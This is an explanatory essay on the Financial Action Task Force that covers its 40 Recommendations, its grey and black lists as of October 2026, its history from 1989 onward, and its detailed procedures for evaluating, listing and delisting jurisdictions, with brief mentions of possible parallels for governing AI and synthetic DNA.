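# Financial Action Task Force listing: how a small club's standard became a worldwide rule, and whether the method could serve AI and biology

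## The Financial Action Task Force, its standards and its two lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets the international standard for fighting money laundering, the financing of terrorism and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments started it in 1989. It has only 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standard. Jurisdictions include places like Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, which have their own financial laws but are not states. Three times a year the FATF publishes two lists of jurisdictions that fall short of the standard, which bankers and journalists call the grey list and the black list.

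The FATF's standards and lists don't rest on a treaty. Some of the rules repeat duties that UN conventions and Security Council resolutions already impose, but a government that ignores the FATF breaks no agreement with it, and the FATF can't fine anyone or take anyone to court. Political scientists might call its rules a club standard, meaning one that a small group of powerful states writes and then presses on states that had no part in writing it. Governments outside the club nonetheless rewrite their laws to get off the grey list. Some researchers think they do it because banks punish listed countries, and others put more weight on what officials believe a listing will do. Critics ask what right the club has to list outsiders. Why governments comply matters outside finance too, because if the same reasons apply elsewhere, the method might also work for rules on artificial intelligence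 or on the making of synthetic DNA.

### What the rules are against

Money laundering is handling the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from. For example, a gang that has tricked pensioners out of their savings passes the money through a dozen borrowed bank accounts, turns it into cryptocurrency and buys a flat with it. Giles Thomson, the British official who became FATF president in July 2026, told reporters that in Thailand stolen money can go from a victim's account to outside the financial system in three to five minutes. Victims take 20 hours on average to notice, he said, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

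Terrorist financing is providing or collecting money for terrorists or their attacks. One example is a shopkeeper who sends part of his honest earnings to a cousin buying explosives. Because the money was earned legally, a bank that checks only where funds came from will miss the financing.

Proliferation financing is providing money or financial services for weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. For example, a front company might pay for machine tools that are invoiced as farm equipment but end up in North Korea's missile programme.

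All three usually need a bank somewhere, and a criminal can choose which country's bank to use. The FATF gives this as its reason for caring about non-members. Its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* argues that global safeguards are only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures. This is a bit overstated, because someone who gets dirty money into a lax banking system generally wants it out again, to spend in London or Dubai, and a bank in a stricter country then has a chance to check it. But that bank sees the money late, when much of the trail is gone, and has to rely on whatever checks the first bank made.

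### The members and the regional bodies

The 40 members are 38 countries and territories plus two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. All G7 countries belong, along with China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and most of western Europe. South Africa is the only member from sub-Saharan Africa. Russia remains a member, but the FATF suspended it in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, and kept the suspension in place in October 2026.

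The members make decisions at a plenary held every February, June and October. Only the plenary can add a jurisdiction to the grey list or remove one, and it acts by consensus (Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, 2025).

All other countries take part through nine regional bodies, which model themselves on the FATF and apply the same standard. According to the Ugandan authority, these bodies help their members put the standard into practice and assess how well they have done it. Four cover Africa and the Middle East: ESAAMLG for eastern and southern Africa, GIABA for the west, GABAC for the centre, and MENAFATF for the Middle East and North Africa.

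The other five bodies are the Asia/Pacific Group (APG), the Caribbean FATF (CFATF), GAFILAT for Latin America, the Council of Europe's Moneyval, and the Eurasian Group, to which Russia and several Central Asian states belong. Nepal deals with the APG, Haiti with the CFATF and Kenya with ESAAMLG. Some countries, such as Canada, belong to both the FATF and a regional body. The FATF and the APG evaluated Canada jointly in 2026.

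Non-members have recently become slightly more involved in the FATF's work. The FATF (2026) reported after its June plenary that Jamaica and Nigeria had taken part as guests, each representing itself, and that the chairs of the regional bodies had joined a new Global Strategy Group, which is only advisory. In October the guests were Barbados, Thailand and Namibia. Namibia had come off the grey list only four months earlier.

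### The 40 Recommendations

The standard itself consists of 40 Recommendations, in seven groups.

| Numbers | Subject | Example of what a country must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Policy and coordination | Work out where its own risks lie |
| 3–4 | Money laundering and confiscation | Make laundering a crime and seize the proceeds |
| 5–8 | Terrorist and proliferation financing | Freeze the assets of people on UN sanctions lists |
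| 9–23 | Preventive measures | Make banks, casinos, lawyers and others identify customers and report suspicious dealings |
| 24–25 | Ownership of companies and trusts | Be able to find the human being behind a company |
| 26–35 | Powers of the authorities | Run supervisors and a financial intelligence unit, the office that analyses suspicious-transaction reports |
| 36–40 | International cooperation | Help foreign prosecutors and extradite suspects |

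The biggest group of standards falls mostly on private firms. Governments write the law, but bank clerks check who the customer is, who really owns the company, and whether the payment makes sense. This is called customer due diligence. Where the risk is higher, the bank must do more, which may include asking for proof of where the money came from or getting a senior manager to approve the account. This is called enhanced due diligence, and much of the argument about the lists is over when a bank must do it.

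Under Recommendation 1, countries and banks should put the most effort where the risk is greatest and less elsewhere. The FATF calls this the risk-based approach.

The plenary can change the standard for the whole network without any parliament ratifying it. In June 2026, for example, it amended Recommendation 6, on terrorism sanctions, so that freezing assets would not block humanitarian aid.

### One payment through New York

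An invented example shows why a bank's opinion of a country matters. A medicine wholesaler in Kathmandu owes a Turkish drug maker $40,000.

1. The wholesaler asks its bank in Kathmandu to pay, and the bank takes the equivalent in rupees from its account.
2. The Kathmandu bank has no account at the US Federal Reserve. It keeps dollars in an account at a big New York bank, its correspondent, and sends that bank an electronic message with the payer, the payee and the amount. (Recommendation 16 covers what the message must contain.)
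3. The New York bank checks the names against US sanctions lists, looks for anything odd, and takes $40,000 and a fee out of the Kathmandu bank's account.
4. If the drug maker's bank in Istanbul also has an account at that New York bank, the dollars go straight into it. If not, they go over a US payment system to whichever New York bank the Istanbul bank uses.
5. The Istanbul bank credits the drug maker.

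This arrangement is correspondent banking. The New York bank has never met the wholesaler, so it relies on the Kathmandu bank to check its customer and on Nepal's supervisors to enforce that check. US rules therefore require banks to weigh the foreign bank's business, the purpose of the account and the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's home country (National Law Review, 2026).

If the New York bank closes the account, it loses one modest client, but the Kathmandu bank can't send dollars until it finds another correspondent. This is true even though the Kathmandu bank is still solvent and the wholesaler still has its rupees. The Kathmandu bank might go through a larger bank in Singapore or Mumbai that has its own New York account, which adds another intermediary, another fee and another set of checks. The closed account probably also carried migrants' remittances and payments for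 fuel, so those stop too.

If nobody will do business with the bank, some customers will turn to informal money dealers. In Nepal this is called hundi, and the FATF has told Nepal, among other tasks, to find and punish the larger illegal hundi dealers without hindering access to finance. Banks are said to be de-risking when they drop a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each case. This can push money out of the system that the Recommendations were written to monitor.

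### The grey list

The grey list's official name is "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". A government on it has made a high-level political commitment to an action plan, which is a list of reforms with deadlines. The plans vary a lot. Kuwait, which joined the list in February 2026, has three items to finish, including better information in its register of company owners. Lebanon has ten to finish, in what the FATF calls a challenging social, economic and security situation.

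Grey-listing carries no sanction, and the FATF asks little of other countries in response to it. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF (2026) wrote that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to grey-listed jurisdictions. It encourages governments to consider the information in their own risk analysis, adds that its standards do not envisage de-risking, and asks that remittances, humanitarian aid and legitimate charity work continue.

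That is the FATF's position, but lawmakers can attach their own consequences. British law used to require enhanced due diligence for "high risk third countries", which included those on the grey list. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 the automatic duty has covered only black-listed countries, though firms must still do more wherever they judge the risk to be high. The European Union keeps a separate list, and EU banks must apply enhanced checks to the countries on it. Crowell & Moring's *EU Amendments To List Of High-Risk AML/CTF Countries* (2026) records that the EU added Russia, which is on neither FATF list, in January 2026.

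### The black list

The FATF asks other countries to apply enhanced due diligence, in proportion to the risk, to every country on the black list, officially called "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". In the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures, which are restrictions on financial dealings with the country. HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026) reports that, under the countermeasures in force against Iran and North Korea, other countries should refuse to let banks from the two countries open branches or subsidiaries, forbid new correspondent relationships with them, and review existing ones.

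Unlike the grey list, these calls are backed by a rule in the standard. Recommendation 19 requires countries to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence when the FATF calls for it, and to be able to impose countermeasures. A country that can't do so loses marks in its own mutual evaluation, a review of its laws and practice by outside assessors.

Even a black-listing is not an embargo. India's central bank told the firms it regulates that the FATF's notices do not stop legitimate trade and business with the countries concerned (Business Standard, *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list*, 2026). Much of the isolation of Iran and North Korea comes from UN and national sanctions, which apply whatever the FATF decides.

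### Who is on the lists

The plenary of 28 to 30 October 2026 left the black list unchanged. It removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no one. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), dated 19 June, lists 22 jurisdictions, so 18 remain on the grey list.

| List | Jurisdictions after 30 October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other countries |
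|---|---|---|
| Black | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures |
| Black | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account in risk analysis |

The three countries on the black list are there for different reasons. The main concern with North Korea is the financing of weapons. Iran agreed an action plan in 2016 and has left most of it undone; the FATF still wants it to make terrorist financing a crime and to set up a working system of targeted financial sanctions, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Myanmar, on the list since October 2022, now draws criticism mainly for its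 scam compounds, where gangs run online fraud, partly with coerced workers. The FATF has said it will consider countermeasures if Myanmar makes no further progress by February 2027.

Coming off the grey list does not clear a country everywhere at once. Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were still on the EU's list in mid-November, as the Ukrainian finance site Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026) pointed out, so European banks had to go on applying the extra checks. (Bulgaria is in the EU, whose list covers only outsiders.)

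Some countries stay on the grey list for a long time. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021, and every deadline in its plan has since expired. Vietnam's case is more urgent. In October the FATF expressed significant concern about the country's slow progress and gave it until February 2027 to show tangible improvement, after which the FATF "will consider next steps".

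## How a G7 initiative became a worldwide standard, 1989 to 2012

The G7 at first gave the FATF only one year to do its work, and the FATF published no list for its first ten years. By 2012 more than 180 countries had endorsed its standard. Over that period, its members sometimes persuaded other governments and sometimes relied on the legal authority of bodies that nearly every state has joined, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations. From 2000 they also threatened non-member countries.

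### Sixteen founders and a one-year job

In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the president of the European Commission met in Paris. Drugs were high on their agenda. The UN estimated the worldwide proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion for 1987, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019), and traffickers moved their profits through ordinary banks. Many countries had no law against money laundering, so investigators often could not follow the money abroad.

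The United States had made money laundering a crime in the 1980s and wanted other countries to do the same. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse said American officials saw that acting alone would put US banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones and wouldn't stop the laundering. So they took the matter to the G7.

The FATF's own history names sixteen founding members: the seven G7 states, the European Commission, and Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Some academic histories say eleven, but the summary of the FATF's first report, FATF (1990), also supports sixteen. It says the G7 invited the other eight countries for their expertise and because some were particularly concerned by laundering. Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland were all known for bank secrecy, so a standard written without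 them would have left launderers some obvious places to move their money.

Three working groups looked at laundering methods, legal questions, and administrative and financial cooperation. Within a year the FATF produced a report with the first 40 Recommendations. This step relied on persuasion, which was fairly easy because the governments that accepted the rules had just written them.

### Ten years of peer review

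In 1991 the members began checking on each other, starting with a questionnaire. Each government ticked yes or no for whether it had carried out each Recommendation, or planned to. Members soon found that they learned very little from the answers, and by 1993 they were asking for explanations.

They also began mutual evaluations. Officials from other member countries spent about a week in the country under review, interviewed the people who ran its system and wrote a report. The plenary then discussed the report, with one delegate appointed to lead the questioning. The country could argue back, and delegates from Mexico and the United States have both described persuading the plenary to raise a rating from non-compliant to partially compliant by explaining how a domestic law worked in practice.

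The members considered blacklists in these early years and rejected them. The closest they came to a penalty was Recommendation 21 (now Recommendation 19), which told banks to take special care with business from countries with weak rules but set out no procedure for identifying those countries.

Turkey and Austria tested this arrangement. Turkey had not made money laundering a crime, and Austrian banks still offered anonymous accounts. By 1996 the other members had decided that these gaps were damaging the whole effort, and they improvised a series of steps. The government first had to keep reporting to the plenary. If that failed, the FATF president wrote letters and a delegation visited. The last step was expulsion, together with a call on banks to be careful with transactions from the country. The other members relented once Turkey and Austria were cooperating, though neither yet fully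 met the standard.

So the members had threatened fellow members before they listed any outsider. But they did so only after years of questionnaires and discussion, and they stopped early.

### Regional bodies for everyone else

The FATF's membership list shows 28 members by 1992, nearly all rich and none in Africa or Latin America. Admitting every country would have changed who wrote the rules, and the members didn't want that. From 1993 governments set up the regional bodies instead, and a country that joined one agreed to let its neighbours evaluate it.

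In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, former US Treasury official Zerden (2022) describes the regional bodies as a way to apply the standard to non-members without fundamentally changing how the FATF was governed. Morse more bluntly describes an "early coercive process" in which the members told other governments to comply, whether or not those governments had been involved in making the standards.

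The FATF gives a friendlier account, presenting the regional bodies as voluntary associations that know local conditions and provide training, and there is some truth in that too. The South American body, for instance, held a course for its assessors in September 2001. At first each regional body had its own way of checking its members, but by 2004 all of them had agreed to use the FATF's method. A Ugandan official might then assess Zambia, but would use questions written in Paris.

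Much of this was persuasion, in that officials learned the standard by applying it to each other. But joining became less voluntary over time. Under the present rules, a jurisdiction can be put under review solely for staying out of the regional bodies.

### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

In the 1990s the members grew worried about small financial centres that seemed to be using weak rules to attract business. The Seychelles in particular had moved to profit from laundered money. Peer review was no use against a government that was not a member and profited from weak rules.

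In February 2000 the FATF announced the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories exercise, usually shortened to NCCT. FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* sets out the procedure:

1. Members chose which jurisdictions to review, going by their own experience of dealing with them.
2. The FATF told those jurisdictions that a review was coming.
3. One of four regional groups, made up of officials from member governments, collected the jurisdiction's laws and compared them with 25 criteria.
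4. The group sent its draft report to the jurisdiction for comment and then met its officials face to face.
5. The plenary discussed the report and adopted it.

The 25 criteria came from the most important of the 40 Recommendations. They included excessive bank secrecy and refusal to help foreign investigators.

The FATF published its first list in June 2000, four months after announcing the procedure. The list included Israel, Russia and Liechtenstein. Over two rounds, the FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories and named 23 of them as non-cooperative, 15 in 2000 and 8 in 2001. (Some histories give 16 for the first year, but the FATF's own figures add up only with 15.)

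Nauru, a Pacific island with a population of about 12,000, received the toughest treatment. It had 400 offshore banks, according to the Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*. On 5 December 2001 it became the first jurisdiction against which the FATF called for countermeasures, which went beyond the general warning in Recommendation 21. Members would step up surveillance and reporting of transactions with Nauru, and could gradually add further measures.

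This was plainly a threat, and it worked in the sense that all 23 changed their rules enough to get off the list, the last of them in October 2006. (The FATF published its final report on the exercise a year later, which may be why some accounts, including its own anniversary history, give 2007 as the end date.) The figures don't show how much the new laws did once they were passed, or whether governments were reacting to real financial losses or to the fear of them.

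Large listed countries also had an incentive to comply, because they could hope to become members. The FATF admits states that it considers strategically important. Russia became a member within three years of its listing, and a Russian official, Vladimir Nechaev, was FATF president in 2013–14. Israel joined in 2018. Shlomit Wagman, who led its delegation, credited the FATF's monitoring and pressure with an extensive revision of Israeli law. Smaller places such as Nauru had no prospect of membership, so for them listing was closer to a pure threat.

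Listed governments also complained about being judged by a body they hadn't joined, and some FATF members had doubts too. The FATF had given Austria years to deal with its anonymous accounts, while a non-member could go from first review to public listing in a few months. The complaint that mattered most in practice came from the IMF and the World Bank, whose help the FATF needed.

### Terrorist financing after September 2001

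The US commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 estimated that they cost between $300,000 and $500,000 to mount. Morse points out that most of the money reached the hijackers by ordinary bank transfer from abroad, and no bank flagged any of it as suspicious. She counts fewer than ten countries that had a law against terrorist financing at the time.

The FATF responded with eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, and later added a ninth on cash carried across borders. The FATF's *20 years* records that members made a firm political commitment to act on them quickly and called on all countries to do the same.

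In September 2001, weeks after the attacks, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, a binding order that all states make terrorist financing a crime. Many governments passed laws, but Morse says that these had big gaps, and she counts only about 20 countries with strong ones in 2009. If her count is right, the shock of the attacks and a binding UN order were not enough to get most governments to write a good law. Some of them may have lacked the lawyers and officials to do it.

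### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank could help the FATF in ways its own members couldn't. Nearly every country belongs to both. IMF members have a treaty obligation to let its staff examine their economies at regular intervals, in reviews called Article IV consultations. Both institutions also had economists and lawyers who were used to asking finance ministries difficult questions.

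In July and August 2002 their boards approved a 12-month pilot in which staff would assess countries using the FATF's method, according to a later IMF review. The two institutions had refused to cooperate while the NCCT exercise was going on. The FATF reviewed no new jurisdictions after 2001, and the pilot began the next year, so it seems to have given up adding names in return for their cooperation. It kept the pressure on the countries already named, which stayed on the list until they had done what was asked, some of them for four more years.

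The FATF gave up new listings, its strongest tool, but gained access to countries that had no obligations to it. In 2004 the boards made this work a regular part of the two institutions' activities, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *AML/CFT Standards* (2005), and in 2005 the IMF's board endorsed the ninth Special Recommendation. The IMF also said it would focus more on the difficulties countries had in applying the standard.

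Iran shows how the arrangement could work. It was not an FATF member, and the old list had closed. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement Regarding Iran* (October 2007), the FATF told Iran to fix its deficiencies urgently, "including those identified in the 2006 International Monetary Fund Article IV Consultation Report". The IMF had the right to examine Iran as a member, and the FATF could then use the findings in a public warning.

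The IMF and the World Bank gave the inspections legal authority, since countries had to let the IMF in, but the Recommendations themselves were no more binding than before. The two institutions also did a lot to persuade governments, offering advice and training to those that wanted to comply.

### The Security Council

The Security Council went further than the IMF and the World Bank by backing the Recommendations in its resolutions, including Resolution 1617 of 2005. According to the FATF's history, a series of resolutions called on states to suppress terrorist financing, in part by fully implementing the Recommendations.

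The legal force of a Security Council resolution depends on its verb. When the Council "decides" something, as in Resolution 1373, it can bind every UN member. When it "urges" states or "calls on" them to act, lawyers usually read that as a strong recommendation. So a government that ignored the Recommendations in 2006 was probably not breaching international law for that alone, although it could no longer credibly argue that they were only the private rules of a few rich countries.

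Critics of the FATF can fairly reply that the same few countries were well placed in the Council. In 2005 four of its five permanent members (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to the FATF, and China joined in 2006–07. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so the permanent members couldn't have passed it alone.

### The G20 and the present lists

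In 2007 the FATF set up the International Co-operation Review Group to replace the NCCT exercise. The group would review members and non-members under the same process, which answered part of the complaint about double standards. It attracted little attention for its first two years.

After the financial crisis struck, the G20, which brings together the G7 and large emerging economies, called on the FATF in 2009 to strengthen its process and publicly name the countries that fell short. The FATF had already begun to revise its procedures, but the G20 gave the new lists political backing that the NCCT exercise had never had. India, Indonesia and South Korea were in the G20 but not yet in the FATF at the time. India and South Korea joined the FATF within about a year.

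The FATF published the first of the present lists in February 2010. The first countries named included Greece, a FATF member since the early 1990s, and Indonesia, whose leaders had taken part in the G20. In 2000, the FATF had reserved its list for non-members.

The language had softened too. Instead of calling countries "non-cooperative", the FATF listed most of them in a statement called "Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance: On-going Process". (AML/CFT stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.) This became the grey list, and a separate public statement on the worst cases became the black list. Morse thinks members chose the mild wording partly to avoid the political consequences of openly punishing other governments.

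The new lists still threatened governments, but a country could now avoid the most serious consequences by agreeing to an action plan. The lists may have had a large effect on legislation. Morse counts more than 100 countries with strong laws on terrorist financing by about 2015, up from about 20 in 2009, and she attributes much of the increase to the lists. Other researchers accept that governments feared the lists but find little evidence that being listed harmed countries financially.

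### Proliferation financing and the 2012 revision

In 2012 the FATF took on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, mainly with Iran and North Korea in mind. Tom Keatinge, who runs a centre on financial crime at the British think tank RUSI, calls the path from South American drug money to UN financial sanctions "extreme mission creep" in *Mission creep and a credibility crisis* (2019). The FATF's remit had indeed widened a great deal, but the 2012 step was smaller than it looks, because the Security Council had already imposed sanctions on both countries and UN members were already bound to apply them. The FATF added inspections to check whether they did. A government that had neglected its UN duties could now get a bad rating, and a bad enough set of ratings could lead to a listing.

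The members rewrote the whole standard at the same time and merged the nine Special Recommendations into the 40. The table lists the main versions and how many members could vote on each.

| Year | Change to the standard | FATF members |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | First 40 Recommendations, aimed at drug money | 16 |
| 1996 | First revision, extended to the proceeds of other serious crimes | 28 |
| 2001 | Eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing | 31 |
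| 2003 | Second revision of the 40 | 33 |
| 2004 | Ninth Special Recommendation, on cash carried across borders | 33 |
| 2012 | Third revision, with proliferation financing added and all the rules merged into 40 | 36 |

More than 180 countries endorsed the 2003 version together with the Special Recommendations, according to FATF (2025). Only 33 members had written that version. For the 2012 revision, the FATF worked closely with the regional bodies, the IMF, the World Bank and the UN. Governments outside the FATF could therefore comment through their regional body, but the 36 members made the decision.

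## How a country is evaluated, listed and removed

In 1991 a government answered the FATF's questionnaire by ticking yes or no. An evaluation today takes about a year and a half, and its ratings largely decide whether a country is considered for listing. The FATF wrote the current rulebook, usually called the Procedures, for its fifth round of evaluations (FATF, 2022) and last amended it in June 2026. The thresholds and deadlines come from the October 2024 version (FATF, 2024).

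The fifth round of evaluations opened in 2024, and its first reports came a year later. The programme for the October 2025 meetings lists Belgium and Malaysia as the first countries in the round (FATF, 2025). In 2026 the plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February (FATF, 2026), Canada and Türkiye in June, and Mexico and the United States in October. The FATF says earlier rounds took ten years on average, and it plans to finish this one in six.

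The regional bodies run their own evaluation rounds under a common version of the rules. ESAAMLG, the body for eastern and southern Africa, revised its procedures to match in May 2025 (ESAAMLG, 2025). Countries still in the previous round stay under the old rules, so two sets of thresholds are in force for now.

### The team and the paperwork

Other governments supply the assessors. A team usually has five or six, including at least one lawyer, one specialist in financial regulation and one person from law enforcement. They must have passed a training course and must declare any conflict of interest. Staff from the FATF's secretariat help them and draft part of the report. Each member must supply a minimum number of experts over the round, and a member that hasn't done so by June 2031 will have to pay a charge instead.

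The country under review has to show assessors that it meets the standard. A country whose police pursue money launderers but keep no records of it will probably get a poor rating. The Swiss-based Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025) advises governments to gather statistics and update their national risk assessment before the assessors arrive.

The paperwork starts at least seven months before the visit, when the country returns a questionnaire on its laws. In the fifth round, the questionnaire covers only the Recommendations where the country's rules or the FATF's standard have changed since the last assessment. Ratings for the other Recommendations carry over unless the team finds a reason to doubt them. The FATF also invites other governments to report how well the country answers requests for help, and the country can respond to their reports.

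About four months before the visit, the country sends evidence of results, such as case studies and figures for money seized. By then the team has written a scoping note listing which areas deserve more attention and which deserve less. In a country with many casinos and almost no insurance companies, for example, the team might spend two days on casinos and an hour on insurance.

### The visit

The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days, with meetings on nine or ten of them. Assessors meet the ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors and the financial intelligence unit, as well as banks and other private firms. They can ask officials to leave the room if they think a banker won't speak freely in front of the officials. The host government must provide an office and take steps against listening devices.

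Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the ratings, so a government has good reason to hurry bills through parliament in the months before.

### Two sets of ratings

Technical compliance is how closely a country's laws and powers match the 40 Recommendations. The team assesses this mostly at a desk before the visit, and rates the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each Recommendation.

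The FATF rates effectiveness, meaning whether those laws produce results, against 11 goals that it calls Immediate Outcomes. One goal is that the authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute offenders. The possible ratings are high, substantial, moderate and low.

A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness. For example, its parliament might pass a model law against terrorist financing and earn a "compliant" rating, even though the police have never opened a case under it. Such gaps are common. On average, countries' effectiveness ratings are less than half as strong as their technical ones, according to the Basel Institute on Governance.

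### The plenary debate and publication

At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary. The country gets four weeks to comment on a first draft. Outside reviewers, usually three, from countries other than the assessors' own, then check a second draft for consistency with earlier reports but cannot change it. After that, the assessors and the country meet face to face to settle what disagreements they can.

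Delegations from the other members then send comments, and the co-chairs of the FATF's working group on evaluations draw up a list of disputes to discuss, usually five and at most seven. The working group settles what it can before the plenary meets. The plenary spends three or four hours on each report. It can change a rating only by consensus, so if the members disagree, the assessors' rating stands. A government with allies among the members and a good lawyer still has some advantage, which helps to explain the complaints of bias.

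The adopted report goes to the whole network again. If two or more delegations or secretariats raise the same serious concern within two weeks, the FATF looks at the report again. Otherwise, the report is usually published within six weeks of adoption.

### What brings a country under review

The default after a report is regular follow-up, in which the country reports on its own progress after three years. A single non-compliant or low rating is enough to put a country into enhanced follow-up, where outside experts check its progress instead.

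The worst cases go to the International Co-operation Review Group, which runs the listing process. Any one of the grounds in the table is enough for a referral.

| Ground for review | Previous round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant or partially compliant ratings, out of 40 | 20 or more | 15 or more |
| Such ratings on the six core Recommendations | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Low or moderate effectiveness, out of 11 outcomes | 9 or more, with at least 2 low | 9 or more, with at least 2 low |
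| Low effectiveness, out of 11 outcomes | 6 or more | 6 or more |
| Membership and openness | Country is in no regional body, or won't allow timely publication of its results | The same |
| Nomination | By an FATF member or a regional body | By any FATF or regional-body delegation |

The six core Recommendations are 3 (the money laundering offence), 5 (the terrorist financing offence), 6 (sanctions on terrorists), 10 (customer due diligence), 11 (record keeping) and 20 (reporting suspicious transactions).

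The FATF's public page on listing gives the older threshold of 20 poor technical ratings, which still applies to countries in the previous round. A country with 17 would avoid a review under the old rules but face one under the new ones.

Unlike the other grounds, nomination does not require a bad report. A delegation can nominate a country if it poses a serious risk, its laws miss important parts of the standard, it has regressed since its evaluation, or it persistently fails to help foreign investigators. The delegation must submit the nomination in writing at least a month before the review group meets, with supporting material such as actual cases. The plenary then decides whether to take it up.

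If it does, the country goes straight into active review, without the one-year grace period that a badly rated country gets. A government with a grievance could misuse this process, but it would have to bring evidence and persuade the rest of the plenary.

### Which countries go first

A country that meets one of these grounds doesn't always go into active review. The FATF has long looked first at countries with larger financial systems, and before October 2024 its usual cut-off was $5 billion in financial assets. Around that time, African countries made up more than half of the grey list, and critics complained that the list punished poor countries whose banks hardly mattered to the rest of the world.

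In October 2024 FATF (2024) changed the priorities. The review group now gives priority to a country if it is:

- an FATF member,
- on the World Bank's list of high-income countries, unless its financial sector has two or fewer banks, or
- home to more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly all the cash and bank deposits in the country.

All other countries go into a pool. Regional bodies or the FATF keep following up on them, and the review group can take a country out of the pool at any meeting. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round.

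The FATF has described in two ways its extra rule for countries that the UN classes as least developed. In its announcement, such a country stays out of active review unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under the Procedures, a least developed country with more than $10 billion in broad money goes into the review pool unless the review group agrees that it does *not* pose a significant risk. The FATF works by consensus, so if members disagree about the risk, the country escapes review under the announcement's wording but not under the Procedures. Under either version, a least developed country can get two years to improve instead of one.

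Ratings alone would put most of the least developed countries under review. At the October 2026 plenary, Thomson reported that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in these countries had been rated low. That is about nine of the eleven outcomes for an average country, and six low ratings are enough for a review. So whether such a country reaches the grey list now depends mainly on its size and how members judge its risks.

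The Tribune reported that the same plenary agreed to strengthen support for lower-capacity countries through what it called a proportionate, risk-based approach. The FATF did not change its standard, so an assessor who finds no prosecutions in a poor country will presumably still rate that outcome low.

### From observation to action plan

Each evaluation report comes with a Roadmap, a short list of the most important things to fix. A country that has met a ground for review and has priority gets an observation period, generally 12 months, to work through the Roadmap. For an FATF member, the period starts when the plenary adopts the report. For other countries, it starts when the FATF approves the Roadmap, normally at the first FATF plenary after the regional body adopts the report.

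At the end of the period, one of four regional Joint Groups reviews the country's progress and rates each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. One group covers Africa, one the Americas, one Asia and the Pacific, and one Europe, Eurasia, the Middle East and North Africa. If every action is at least largely addressed, the country leaves the process without being listed.

A country can make substantial progress and still be listed. Kuwait's report came out of the plenary in June 2024, and the FATF said that by February 2026 the country had made significant progress on the "vast majority" of its recommended actions. The FATF listed it anyway, with three items left. By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. A few of the other 25 may still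 have been under observation then.

If work remains, the Joint Group draws up an action plan with deadlines, in consultation with the country. The FATF then asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan, in practice from a minister or someone more senior. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the FATF publishes the country's name on the grey list.

Many of the items call for results as well as laws. The plans for Angola, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, for instance, all include showing an increase in money laundering investigations and prosecutions. A country can also receive a second plan before it finishes its first, as Pakistan did.

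After listing, the country reports to its Joint Group. The groups meet three times a year, and a country can use the meetings to ask for advice as well as present its progress, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority points out. A country can report at every second plenary if nothing in its plan falls due early on, but it has to report at every plenary if it misses the deadlines for most of the plan.

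### How the plenary decides

The FATF decides listings by consensus rather than by vote, and the Procedures don't specify how many objections are enough to block one. In the Joint Groups, the co-chairs judge whether the group agrees. How much friendly members can help a country depends mostly on what happens when members disagree.

If a Joint Group agrees that a country has not fixed its problems, the Joint Group's proposal goes to the review group and then to the plenary, which adopts it unless there is a consensus to change it. Two or three governments friendly to the country can't stop the proposal at that stage without persuading everyone else.

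If the Joint Group is split, the review group and then the plenary try to settle the matter. If they fail, the status quo stands, so a country already in active review remains under review, and a country that wants to leave the grey list stays on it. Disagreement therefore generally works against the country under review.

The plenary must reach consensus to adopt any public statement, including the lists, and this can also help the country. A few friendly members might therefore hold up a listing at the last step, or a move from the grey list to the black one, even though they couldn't have stopped the review. The Procedures don't make clear how this fits with the rule that a proposal from a united Joint Group goes through.

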